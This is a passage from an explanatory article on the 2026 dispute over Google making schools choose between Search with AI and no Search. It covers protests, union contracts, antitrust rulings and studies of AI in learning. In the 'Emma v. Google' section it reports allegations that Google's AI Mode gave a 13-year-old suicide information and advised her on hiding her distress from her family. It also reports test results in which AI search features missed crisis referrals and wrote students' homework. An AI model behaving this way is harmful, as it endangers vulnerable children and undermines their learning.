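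Pak's own criticism is that Weingarten promoted the privacy standards without mentioning AI's other harms. This is a fair criticism of the commitments the unions publicized, which are mostly about data and control, but it is less fair to the contract, which goes beyond privacy. Microsoft's copy bans features designed to make students emotionally dependent on a chatbot and requires the company to evaluate its protections against content about self-harm and suicide. It also requires companies to pay for independent research on how their products work for different groups of students. These rules deal with dangers like those in the lawsuit that Clancy described at the rally, although that case concerns AI Mode, which the standard would not cover.

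Still, the contract doesn't address the worry, shared by Weingarten and the coalition's parents, that students who let AI do their work will learn less. A product could meet all ten principles and still write a child's book report. The contract also leaves out AI's environmental impact and the use of artists' work without payment. A contract about school products was unlikely to settle those issues, but they are a large part of why climate campaigners and comics writers protested outside Google.

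The best argument for the unions is the lack of alternatives. Teachers are already using these products, and most of them work in places that have not restricted AI as New York City has. When AFT announced the Microsoft agreement in September, it said that there were no meaningful federal or state rules for AI in schools. Until there are, a district's only protection is its contract, and a small district has little chance of negotiating good terms with Microsoft by itself. Weingarten said in a statement quoted by Education Week that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list." Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* reported that even Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that has criticized Google's policy, applauded the unions for the September agreement, though Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, had reservations.

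The unions can also say that the agreement is only part of their policy. In May the AFT proposed banning student use of AI in elementary schools, screens from kindergarten through second grade, and "social companion" chatbots for children under 16. For young children, this comes close to what the coalition wants. The two sides disagree much more about older students and about teachers' use of AI. The academy exists to encourage teachers to use AI carefully, and a moratorium would stop them from using it.

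The evidence so far supports the unions' claim that the contract gives districts something they did not have. It also supports the critics' objection that the contract leaves others to decide the main question, whether students should be using AI at all. The coalition has taken its argument directly to the union. In AIM for NYC's *Tell AFT*, it asked supporters to rally and hand out flyers for half an hour at an AFT conference, after which they could go inside and take part.

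## The demand for Google Search without AI

*Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026), an NPR report, says that protesters outside Google offices in six cities made "the same ask", that schools should have Search without AI. Pak counted seven cities. This account fits the national campaign better than the New York rally.

In its invitation, AIM complained that Google was making schools choose between its AI and its search engine, which implies that schools should be able to have the search engine without the AI. But the children asked on their signs for no AI in school at all, Clancy wanted to use the moment to leave Google, and Siffert was not troubled by the threat. The coalition wants a moratorium, which the city could satisfy by leaving Google Search off. Search without AI is therefore a fallback for the New York organizers, and the only kind of Google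 Search their main demand would allow.

The demand for Search without AI matters more to some of the protesters' allies. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) reports that Jodi Carreon, who runs Schools Beyond Screens, was excited when she first read that Google would let schools turn off AI, but then learned that those schools would also lose Search.

The argument for the demand, pieced together from what the protesters and their supporters have said, runs roughly like this:

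1. Schools depend on Google Search.
2. Google could supply Search without AI.
3. By withholding that version, Google presses schools to accept AI that they have refused.
4. Google should therefore offer Search without AI.

### How much schools depend on Google Search

Schools clearly depend on Google as a whole. They keep their assignments and documents on its services, and by 2024 they had spent more than $30 billion on laptops for students, with Chromebooks among the most common, Rogelberg reports. But the November 3 policy affects only the search engine, not the laptops, Classroom or Docs, and the evidence that schools can't do without search is weaker. NPR writes that even advocates of less technology in schools know that losing the ability to "Google" something will be a problem for teachers. The inconvenience would be real, but it comes partly from habit, which schools can change.

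Siffert replied at the rally that schools could drop Google entirely and find another search service. If he meant the search engine, this is practical. A district that manages its students' Chromebooks can change the default search engine on all of them from one place. The country's biggest districts, New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago, are weighing other search engines, according to a New York Times report cited in Rubin's *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI*. If Siffert meant all of Google's products, the job is far larger. To avoid a summary at the top of a results page, the city would have to move years of coursework, retrain its teachers and possibly replace working laptops.

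Most of the obvious substitutes for Google Search also have AI. Microsoft's Bing, the largest American rival, puts AI-written answers on its results pages. DuckDuckGo, which advertises itself on privacy, also offers AI answers, but users can turn them off or use a separate web address where its AI features are off by default. That makes it the closest existing match to what the protesters want. However, DuckDuckGo gets many of its ordinary links from Bing, so a school that chose it would still rely indirectly on a large technology company.

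Search engines built for children cover less of the web, which may suit a third grader but frustrate a high school junior. Library databases and online encyclopedias are better than general search engines for a research paper, but they cost money and are clumsy for quick questions, and some of their publishers have also added AI summaries.

Ross warns that a district would also have to check whether a new search engine works with its existing systems. Schools filter what students can reach, and a filter tuned to Google's results may let more through on another search engine. Checking this takes a large district some weeks of staff time, and a small district may have nobody to do it.

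The first step of the argument therefore holds only in a weak form. Losing Google Search would be inconvenient for schools and expensive for some, but they have alternatives. This weakens the charge of coercion, because pressure works only on schools that can't easily switch.

### Whether Google could take the AI out

Phillips refused on the grounds that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". Google had declared at its developer conference earlier in the year that "Google Search is now AI Search", according to TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*. Ross objects that integration explains why Google bundles the two, but doesn't show that a version without generated answers is technically impossible.

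Google has used machine learning to interpret queries and rank pages since at least 2015, and removing it would make the results much worse. If Phillips meant this by "AI", he was right, but the protesters weren't asking Google to remove it. They object to the text that a model writes above the links and to the conversation that a student can start from it. Search had worked without these for a quarter of a century when Google tested the summaries in 2023, as an experiment that people had to sign up for. Google began showing the summaries to American users generally in May 2024.

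Google still offers something close to the older version. Also in May 2024, it added a filter near the search box called Web, which shows only links to web pages. Choosing it removes the AI Overview from that search. A district can also set the browsers it manages to send searches students type in the address bar straight to the links-only page.

The Web filter is good evidence that Google can technically offer Search without AI, but it's a poor tool for a school because the user chooses it, and a student can return to the ordinary results, with AI, in one click. It is unconfirmed whether the filter behaves the same way on every K-12 account. The filter is also part of Search, so it won't help where Search is turned off.

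In July, eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) reported that Google's own administrator controls included no switch for the AI-generated answers alone. In August, Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many of her colleagues had removed students' ability to converse with Google's AI summary on school devices. Districts can control those devices through the browser or a web filter even when Google provides no switch on the student's account.

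Some districts have hidden the summaries as well. Months before Google's announcement, Fairfax County in Virginia, the country's ninth-largest district, developed a browser plug-in that hides AI-generated answers in students' search results, Rubin reports. Niles Community Schools in Michigan built a similar tool early this year and posted it publicly, so districts without their own programmers can try it. Several web-filtering companies sell products that do the same, and Los Angeles reportedly uses one.

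These tools hide the answer after Google has sent it instead of turning it off. A redesign of the results page could break them, and they protect a student only on a browser that the school manages. Still, if a school district in Michigan can give students a results page without AI summaries, it is hard to believe that Google can't. Maintaining and testing a second version of Search for schools would probably take Google some extra work, and it hasn't said publicly how much. The second step of the argument is technically sound, and Google's reasons for refusing are more likely to be commercial or legal.

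### Control or coercion

Mayor Mamdani accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and later co-chaired Mamdani's transition team, also criticized the policy in a post that Rogelberg links to as an example of the charge that Google was exploiting a monopoly to push its AI. Khan had argued in government that dominant technology companies use their hold on one market to win another, and her side saw the policy as a plain case of this. Merod reports that Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the policy a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" at a committee meeting two days after the rally.

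Google disagrees, saying the policy gives schools power they lacked. When NPR asked for comment, the company pointed to its November 3 announcement, where it describes the goal as letting school leaders use AI "as they see fit". That description is fair for the three Gemini products but not for Search, which lacks the one setting the complaining districts want, links without generated answers.

Gonez thinks that Google was retaliating, because the announcement came two months after New York City and Los Angeles restricted students' use of AI. "The timing is not coincidental," she said. But the dates also fit other explanations. Google was already refusing to separate Search from its AI in July, before either district had acted, and the uproar over the August switch-on gave it a separate reason to change the default settings in the fall. The dates do show that Google knew the two largest districts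 had ruled out AI for many of their students when it designed a policy that didn't accommodate them.

Whether this counts as coercion depends on what schools were entitled to. A shopkeeper who stops selling a product hasn't coerced the customers who liked it. Search is free for students, and Google constantly redesigns the results page for everyone. On this view, a district that dislikes the new version can go elsewhere, as Siffert said. The districts can answer that they bought the laptops and built their lessons around Google's services when Search was a list of links, and that Google changed the terms once it had become hard to leave. The protesters have a good point, but it applies more strongly to Google's services as a whole than to the search engine, which is the easiest part to replace.

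The pressure is also greater on districts that restrict AI. A district with no AI policy can simply turn Search on next year, but if a district has promised parents to keep AI away from younger children, its technology office must either take Search away from those children or approve what the district has forbidden. Ross argues that this effect deserves scrutiny whatever Google intended.

A district could turn Search on and then hide the AI with a plug-in or a filter, as some already do, and the terms Google has announced don't appear to forbid this. The district would get roughly what it wants, but this would take some work, and the district would depend on a tool that Google could break by accident. It is fair to say that Google is pressuring these districts, but calling it coercion is a stretch while they can hide the AI or use a different search engine.

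The argument that Google should offer Search without AI needs one more premise, about who should decide whether classrooms use AI. Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, supplied it later in November. She said the decision about AI in a classroom "belongs to the educators leading it, not the executives who stand to ...". Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want Search without AI, even if schools could manage well with DuckDuckGo. The premise should also trouble some of the New York protesters, since an educator who wanted AI in the classroom could appeal to it too.

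### What the antitrust rulings decided

A court ruling supported Mamdani's use of the word "monopoly". In August 2024, in a case brought by the Justice Department and a group of states, the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that run with search results. Google had done this through contracts that paid Apple, Samsung and other companies billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. This kept rivals from reaching the users they needed to improve their own search engines.

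Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. He rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He barred exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google's voice assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered the company to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of the states filed their own appeal in February.

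None of this determines whether schools can have Search without AI. American law allows a company to have a monopoly but forbids certain ways of gaining or keeping one. Mehta ruled against Google's deals with phone makers and browser companies. He did not find anything unlawful about how Google treats schools or about AI Overviews.

One of the remedies addresses a problem similar to the protesters' complaint. Google may not require a phone maker to install one Google app, such as Gemini, in order to get another. A school district that can get Search only with AI might feel that it is in the same position, but the rule protects companies that distribute Google's products, and schools only use them. The rule also treats Gemini as a separate app, whereas an AI Overview is a feature inside Search.

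A school district that wanted to sue would probably have to claim "tying", which means using power over one product to make customers take another. To win, it would have to persuade a court that Search and its AI are two products. Google has recently done well on that point. About a month before the announcement, it won the dismissal of two antitrust suits, one by the homework-help company Chegg and one by Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone. According to NPR, both companies complained that AI Overviews had hurt their business, and their argument depended on showing that AI Overviews was a separate product from Search.

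The remedies could affect schools more slowly. If competitors get useful data from Google, they may build better search engines, giving districts that want to leave Google more alternatives. That won't happen before early 2027, when the new controls arrive.

### Guesses about Google's motives

The Chegg and Penske cases may also explain why Google won't agree to the demand, according to Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade, much of it on education and ethical standards for AI. She told NPR that the judge had dismissed the suits after deciding that Search and AI were one integrated product. An off switch for schools would be "evidence that they can be separated", she said, and would undermine Google's win.

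This is conjecture. Pizzo left the company in 2022 and doesn't claim to know what its lawyers advised. NPR asked antitrust experts about the theory, and they weren't entirely convinced but didn't dismiss it. Google didn't answer NPR's questions about any connection.

The theory explains why a company would refuse something that looks cheap and popular, and why Phillips chose the word "integrated". But Google had no off switch in July, well before the dismissals, so they can't be the original reason, although worry about the lawsuits while they were pending might have been. The refusal also wouldn't give Google much protection, because the Web filter already shows that Google can produce results without a summary. Courts deciding whether two products are separate also look at whether customers want them separately, and the mayor of New York, two national teachers' unions and protesters in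 several cities have now publicly said they do.

Two people outside Google made other, more ordinary guesses. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told Rogelberg that Google was probably "doubling down" to get people to use AI, and that he could see no educational reason for it. José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, thought that integrating the products was "surely reducing internal costs".

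An internal Google presentation from November 2020, about schools in general, said that getting students used to the company's products would bring "that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Google said that such documents "mischaracterized our work." If Google still thinks this way, it has a reason to want children to learn that searching means reading an AI's answer. It also has a reason not to drive them to another search engine, which the November 3 policy risks doing. The decision has therefore puzzled people who assume that Google is simply following its commercial interest.

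### The employees' petition

The Alphabet Workers Union made its November 19 criticism in a petition called "Let Students Search". According to *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule* (Young, 2026), the petition asks Google to let schools turn off the AI features in Search without disrupting their access to the rest of it, which is almost word for word what the protesters demand. The union addressed it to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet; to Elizabeth Hamon Reid, who runs Search; and to Phillips.

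The petition argues that the policy contradicts Google's mission to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible, and that educators should be free to choose how AI enters their teaching. The union added that schools, teachers and parents are important customers, and that if Google loses their trust and business, some of its employees could lose their jobs. Rob Rose, a software engineer who works on Google's education products, said that such decisions "erode the trust schools place in Google".

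Bloomberg counted more than 540 signatures from employees and contractors, and by November 21 Carrillo and Schmitz put the figure at more than 550. Alphabet employs roughly 190,000 people, so about three in a thousand signed. That is too few to show what Google's staff as a whole think, and people who disagree with their employer often don't say so under their own names.

The petition is more useful as evidence that Google could let users turn off AI in Search. Software engineers at the company are among those asking for this option, and they would be unlikely to ask for something they thought impossible. The evidence would be stronger if many of the signers worked on Search, but the reports don't break the signatures down by team.

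The petition also gave the protesters allies with different interests. Google's employees want schools to keep using Google, while Clancy wants the city to stop. Both want an off switch for AI in Search. If Google provided one, the employees would have what they asked for, but Clancy's coalition would still want the chatbot gone.

### Google's position since the rally

Google clarified the policy once, before the rally, and has since softened its tone. A spokesperson told EdSurge, an education news site, that the approach "isn't final" and that Google would "continue to listen to feedback and evolve our approach," Young reports. This leaves room for a change before the controls take effect in early 2027 but doesn't commit Google to one.

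Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with Google's classroom products for almost two decades, expects the company to listen. He told NPR that the policy may have badly damaged the trust Google had built in education, and that the company should simply have said "Our bad". His high school district is working out how to use AI and wants to be ahead in using it, so his irritation suggests that Google has annoyed some of the customers most likely to turn on its AI.

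Merod wrote on December 1 that large school systems were taking a stronger stance against the AI in Google's search engine. On December 7, *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) still described Google's terms as an ultimatum, with Chicago and Los Angeles among the districts resisting it. By then, Google had not announced a version of Search without AI for schools.

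## The demand to keep AI out of classrooms

The AIM coalition wants a moratorium of at least two years, during which New York's schools would not give students the Gemini app, turn on the Gemini tab in Classroom or buy a chatbot from another company. Schools could still do all of these things if Google agreed only to offer them Search without AI. The moratorium would cover Guided Learning, which Google presents as the responsible way for students to use AI, as well as AI Overviews. The demand is also directed at school systems, which can stop giving students generative AI without Google's agreement, whereas only Google can change Google Search.

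On December 1, three weeks after the rally, parents from eight states made a similar demand in a federal lawsuit against Google in Marshall, Texas. They sought no money, only an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026) describes an alternative in the same suit, an order that would let schools and parents control whether students interact with AI. The alternative is much closer to Search without AI, whereas eliminating Gemini would take it away even from districts that had chosen it. The lawyers mention only the stronger remedy in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). Google responded that it already gives schools control over the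 technology in their classrooms and would review the claims.

The organizers of the November rallies gave five reasons for opposing AI in schools: children's safety, their learning, their personal data, Google's marketing and pollution from data centers. The evidence is best on safety and learning, though most of it concerns particular products rather than generative AI as a whole.

### Emma v. Google

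The lawsuit that Clancy described at the rally is the organizers' most serious evidence of danger. The parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google and its parent company in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, where Google has its headquarters. Their lawyers call the girl Emma.

AIM's invitation dated the suit to November 5, but the lawyers had announced it a day earlier. Their case page, EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), gives November 4 as the filing date. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a summary of the complaint that includes its case number, and BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, both give November 2. If November 2 is right, the family sued the day before Google announced its new policy and can't have been reacting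 to it.

Emma's family says she was a straight-A student with no history of mental illness. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on her Chromebook but not Google Search, which included AI Mode. She began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it, late into the night and again as soon as she woke. Her parents allege that its replies convinced her that she had severe psychological disorders, gave her information about suicide and advised her on hiding her distress from her family. On March 17 the school's monitoring software flagged a document she had written. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into Emma's account and saw that she was in danger. Her father stepped in, and Emma survived.

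Some reports, including Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026), say she exchanged the messages with Gemini. Here "Gemini" refers to the model behind AI Mode, not the Gemini app, which her school had blocked.

The family makes eight legal claims. Two are for strict liability, one over the product's design and the other over a failure to warn. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. Three more claims allege negligence. The other three allege fraudulent concealment, negligent infliction of emotional distress and a breach of California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect this year. That law covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, so Google may well argue that it doesn't apply to a search feature.

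Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them "very seriously". It says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that the safeguards were "obviously insufficient" because Emma could keep going back.

No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny summarized the complaint on November 6, and the December reports on the Texas lawsuit mention no ruling. The full chat records are not public. Causation is likely to be the hardest question. Emma's crisis began in the same months as her heavy use of AI Mode, and Google could argue that she turned to it because she was already becoming ill. Google could also blame the school. According to EdTech Law Center, the school had misconfigured its monitoring software, so the alert went to a counselor who had left nine months earlier.

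If the allegations are true, a school can block every chatbot it knows about and still give a child one through Search. Google's November 3 policy turns off Search and the AI inside it together by default, though AFP mistakenly reported that the AI in Search was not among the tools to be turned off. Under the new default, Emma would have had no AI Mode until her school turned Search back on.

The case is therefore a strong argument for a separate switch for AI Mode. A moratorium would have protected Emma too, but so would several smaller measures, including a limit on late-night use of school laptops. In its reply to the Texas suit, Google mentioned "digital curfews" among the controls schools already have. Liddell wants schools to keep Search off until Google removes AI Mode or ensures that "every single student is always safe" when using AI. No company could meet the second condition, so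 in practice he is asking for removal.

### Common Sense Media's test

The organizers cited a test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which tried to measure how often the AI in Search fails, something one family's experience can't show. According to Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), researchers ran more than 2,600 prompts through AI Overviews and AI Mode between May 19 and July 1. They used accounts for a fictional 11-year-old with parental supervision and a fictional 15-year-old without it, both with Google's explicit-content filter on. The two ages got much the same answers.

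The researchers identified 214 prompts for each feature that clearly called for a crisis hotline or a medical referral. AI Overviews supplied one 58% of the time and AI Mode 77% of the time. Common Sense Media had set 95% as its minimum. The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject of the prompts | AI Overviews gave a hotline or medical referral | AI Mode gave a hotline or medical referral |
|---|---|---|
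| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Drugs and alcohol | 63% | 77% |

AI Overviews responded appropriately to 71% of explicit statements about suicide and about half of indirect ones. AI Mode gave a hotline or referral in 96% of cases, which is above the minimum.

The researchers also gave AI Mode 180 homework assignments, half of them math problems and half humanities essays. For every assignment, it returned something a student could hand in. When the researchers repeated history questions word for word, 43% of the repeats produced materially different answers. The features did better on other tests: they reliably turned away romantic attachment, and 92% of their history answers were at least adequate.

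Common Sense Media gave the features its lowest rating, "unacceptable risk". A product gets this rating if a severe harm occurs at a meaningful rate, even if the product does well elsewhere. Common Sense Media also faulted Google because nobody could turn the features off.

Klein (2026) reports in *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* that Google disputed the method, calling the prompts "ambiguous and contrived" and saying it could not replicate many of the results. Google also argued that wrongly assuming a child is in crisis can do harm. Common Sense Media cites research that offering help to people who don't need it is harmless, which makes missing a crisis the much worse error. Google has the weaker case here, at least for the explicit statements, which weren't ambiguous.

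The test has other limits. It used family accounts, so results on school accounts could differ. It did not compare the AI responses with a results page without AI, which is what many of the protesters want. Google said it had changed the responses to some of the prompts, but Common Sense Media had not checked those changes before publishing. The institute also takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it tests, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

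AI Mode, the feature Emma used, scored 96% on the test, which makes it harder to cite the test alongside her case. The two can still be consistent, because the researchers tested single searches and short sequences, whereas Emma's conversations went on for months. Google may also have improved AI Mode between March and May. A chatbot that offers a hotline almost every time can still be bad for a child who talks to it all night. The researchers noted that a user could carry on with the conversation after a crisis, which is close to Liddell's complaint.

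Common Sense Media did not conclude that schools should give up generative AI, but its first recommendation to Google was to turn off the AI in Search by default for minors and school accounts and give schools and parents a switch for it. It advised elementary school teachers to keep students off Google Search and send them to databases that school librarians have vetted, Klein reports. Justin Reich, the MIT researcher who criticized the August rollout, says in *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026) that teachers "probably need to turn a bunch of this off" until companies fix these problems.

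### What chatbots do to learning

The Chicago organizers made the fullest argument about learning, writing in *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools* that instant answers short-circuit the hard work of "thinking, discovering and creating". Common Sense Media's homework result shows that AI Mode will do students' work for them, but not how that affects the students. To find that out, researchers have to give some students a chatbot, withhold it from others and then test everyone without it.

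Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with AI in math classes at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023 and published the results in PNAS in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 ninth- through eleventh-grade classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practiced with textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints written with teachers' help and withhold the answer. After practicing, all the students took an exam without AI.

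During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which had never had AI. The GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. Many students with GPT Base had just asked for the answers, and they didn't realize afterward that they had learned less.

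This is good evidence for the organizers' argument because, judging by Common Sense Media's findings, AI Mode works much more like GPT Base than GPT Tutor. It is also evidence that a tool's design matters. But GPT Tutor only removed the damage. Despite very high practice scores, its students ended up no better at math than students who used a textbook.

The trial covered one school and one subject, and students took the exam soon after the practice, so it doesn't show what a year of such help would do. It also used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which made many mistakes on the practice problems that current models would rarely make. A better model would probably raise the practice scores, but there is no obvious reason why students would learn more from copying correct answers than from copying wrong ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*,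 a 2026 meta-analysis of university studies, found no significant difference between results with ChatGPT's 3.5 and 4 versions. Both versions are old now, so this is only weak evidence that the Turkish result still holds.

Google's main evidence for Guided Learning is an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, ran with the country's education ministry and an organization called Fab AI. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of randomized trials, the researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 48 seventh- and eighth-grade math classrooms either to use Guided Learning in half of each week's lessons or to continue as usual. They enrolled 1,763 students and analyzed results for 1,423.

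Rojas (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* that classes with Guided Learning gained 0.258 standard deviations more in math than the others. That would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, a large effect for eight weeks. Google equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. The equivalent would be lower in New York, because Google's figure assumes that students in schools like these normally gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. American middle schoolers usually gain about 0.3 a year in math, so the same improvement would be worth somewhat less than a year.

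The comparison group had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Guided Learning from the effects of new equipment, extra attention or any decent math software. Google also didn't compare Guided Learning with an unrestricted chatbot. Students who were already strong in math gained the most, so the tool could widen the gap between stronger and weaker students even while helping most of them.

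Google also has preliminary results from more than 300 University of Tokyo students who studied statistics for half a day. Those with standard online resources improved by 5.3 percentage points, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1. The participants were adults at one of Japan's most selective universities, so the trial provides almost no evidence about how the tool would affect a thirteen-year-old working on a physics problem. Google had not published the full report when it briefed journalists.

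Google introduced Guided Learning in August 2025, so both trials used much newer models than the Turkish trial did. The two trials are a better guide to what schools can buy today, but Google had a commercial interest in the results, and neither trial took place in an American school.

Four Norms told parents that there was "no evidence" that Chromebooks, Classroom or Gemini had improved learning. The Sierra Leone trial makes that claim too strong for Gemini. It would be fairer to say that nobody has yet shown that Gemini improves learning in American classrooms, which is still a reasonable objection to a product already in many of them.

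A more practical problem is that students can leave Guided Learning. When Common Sense Media tested the school version of Gemini in January, it found that students could easily switch out of Guided Learning and that it would write full essays when asked, Torney writes. A teacher can notice this in a supervised lesson, but a student working at home can turn Google's version of GPT Tutor into GPT Base with a click or a request. Several members of Congress, who asked federal agencies on December 1 to investigate Google, objected that the company was still refining Guided Learning and so was treating students "as guinea pigs", ABC News reports.

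### Data, brand loyalty and pollution

The organizers' other three objections would apply even to a chatbot that taught well.

The parents' complaint about student data is largely about consent. In a 2025 class action over data collection on Chromebooks and school accounts, Google argued that it did not need parents' permission because schools had given theirs, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). That may prove to be the law, but these parents object to schools consenting on their behalf. In *Updates on how we're using AI to support students and educators*, a post about the Gemini chatbot, Google promised not to use education users' chats to improve its AI models, but it is less clear that the promise covers AI Mode. Emma's lawyers also say that Google withholds records of students' AI conversations from parents and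 schools, although adults with personal accounts can see their own. A contract or a law could fix most of these problems without removing AI, as the teachers' unions' agreement with Anthropic partly does.

The phrase "pipeline of future users" comes from the same internal Google documents as the 2020 presentation about winning students' loyalty early. Roth reported for The Verge that the documents emerged in a lawsuit by school districts, families and state attorneys general. They are heavily redacted and older than Gemini. They show that Google saw a commercial benefit in schools, but not that its products harm students. They are most useful as a reason to want trials that Google hasn't run.

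Pollution is the weakest of the three arguments for keeping AI out of schools. AIM's invitation, *Tell Google*, includes no figures on it. Data centers use a great deal of electricity, and some pollute the air nearby. But Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, ten prompts every school day from each of the city's roughly 900,000 public school students would use about as much electricity in a year as 40 American homes. The estimate excludes training the models, and long conversations use more. Even so, removing AI from schools would do very little to limit its effect on the climate, except perhaps as a symbol.

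### A ban, age limits or better tools

The evidence doesn't support a permanent ban on generative AI through twelfth grade. The harm that Bastani and colleagues measured came from one way of setting up a chatbot and largely disappeared with another. Emma's case and Common Sense Media's test both concern the AI in Search, which schools could do without while still using other AI tools. Google's trial, despite its limits, found a benefit when students used AI in lessons.

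A moratorium is easier to defend because it is temporary. Its supporters can argue that Google should have to show its tools help American students before schools hand them out, and that a child who learns less for a year can't easily catch up. Schools would give up little by waiting, since no trial has yet shown what their students would miss. But a pause doesn't produce evidence by itself. Someone has to test the tools on students, and AIM opposes the city's plan to try some of them in high schools.

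Age limits fit some of the evidence. Young children are worse at judging whether an answer is reliable. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, an October 2026 analysis of AI in primary school math, argues that uncritical trust in chatbots is probably a bigger problem at that age because children are still learning to monitor their own thinking. The analysis did not test this experimentally, and none of the trials in Turkey, Sierra Leone and Japan included elementary school students. With no good evidence of benefit and some reason to expect more harm, keeping chatbots away from young children seems sensible. But a rule that stopped at the end of elementary school would not have protected the Turkish students who lost ground, who were in high school, or Emma, who was 13.

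For older students, the evidence best supports a tool that withholds answers and that students can't switch out of. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, similarly concluded that AI can support students' control of their own learning when its design forbids it to answer for them and sets clear safety rules. Google's planned Guided Learning setting for Search could be a step toward this if, as Ross reported, it replaces the open-ended chat. The setting would need to stay in place when a student asks it to write the essay, and Common Sense Media's experience with Gemini gives schools good reason to check that it does.

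The usual argument for keeping AI in school is that students already use it at home. Three-quarters of Americans aged 9 to 17 use the AI answers in search results, according to a Common Sense Media survey that Grabenstein cites. A school ban doesn't cover their phones or personal accounts, and students who will use these tools anyway are better off if someone has shown them how the tools go wrong. Torney suggested to Klein that students run the same prompt several times and discuss why the answers differ.

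This is a good argument for teaching students about AI, but it doesn't follow that every student needs a chatbot on a laptop that goes home at night. A teacher can run Torney's exercise on one screen at the front of the room. One of the mothers in the Texas suit bought her son a Chromebook because his homework was online, and she now tries to stop him from leaning on AI to do it. "If I have to monitor every single keystroke," she told Bloomberg in a report that Claims Journal carried, "then what does that do to my relationship with my kid?" For her, children's use of AI at home is partly the school's doing.

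Supervised practice is a better reason to keep some AI in classrooms. The gains in Sierra Leone came from scheduled lessons, and a teacher in the room can see who is working and who is copying. That would justify a locked tutoring tool in class for older students, with open-ended chat turned off on every school account.

Los Angeles already has part of this arrangement. ABC News reports that the district turned off AI Mode on students' school devices at the beginning of the school year and AI Overviews in November, though Merod gives an earlier date for AI Overviews. Teachers and other staff still have AI Mode, so a teacher can show the class one of its answers and ask what is wrong with it.

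## What protesters asked of New York City and New York State

Only the city or state could meet several of the demands made outside Google's offices. Pak asked readers to tell Mayor Mamdani to cancel the AI pilots the city is planning for its high schools. Senator Gounardes and Distraction Free Schools wanted the state legislature to pass the New York Focus Act. AIM's moratorium, the coalition's main demand, would require a city order or a state law.

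### Who should decide

The protesters held that families and educators should decide what enters a classroom. In *Tell Google*, AIM objected to the technology industry "dictating the terms of our kids' educational experiences". Almost everyone in the dispute agrees with this principle. Google says that "schools are in control", and the mayor says much the same about public schools and corporations. They can all agree because the principle doesn't cover cases where families and educators want different things.

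When the city restricted AI in September, City Council member Gale Brewer said children needed to be prepared to use it safely and to question what it produces. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, a trade group with Google among its founding members, went further and wanted high school students to have more than an hour a week with AI career tools. Parents who share that view did not rally outside Google, but a citywide moratorium would also apply to their children.

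A moratorium would also overrule any teacher or principal who wanted to use AI with students. That may still be consistent with the principle, because schools make many decisions collectively and one family can't easily keep its child away from a tool the whole class uses. But AIM needs a powerful mayor to get the moratorium. Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*, a report on the April rally, includes the argument that Mamdani controls the schools and could order the pause himself. The teachers' caucus MORE-UFT, which belongs to the coalition, considers mayoral control undemocratic and accuses Mamdani of flip-flopping on it, but also presses him to use it.

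### The city's one-year ban

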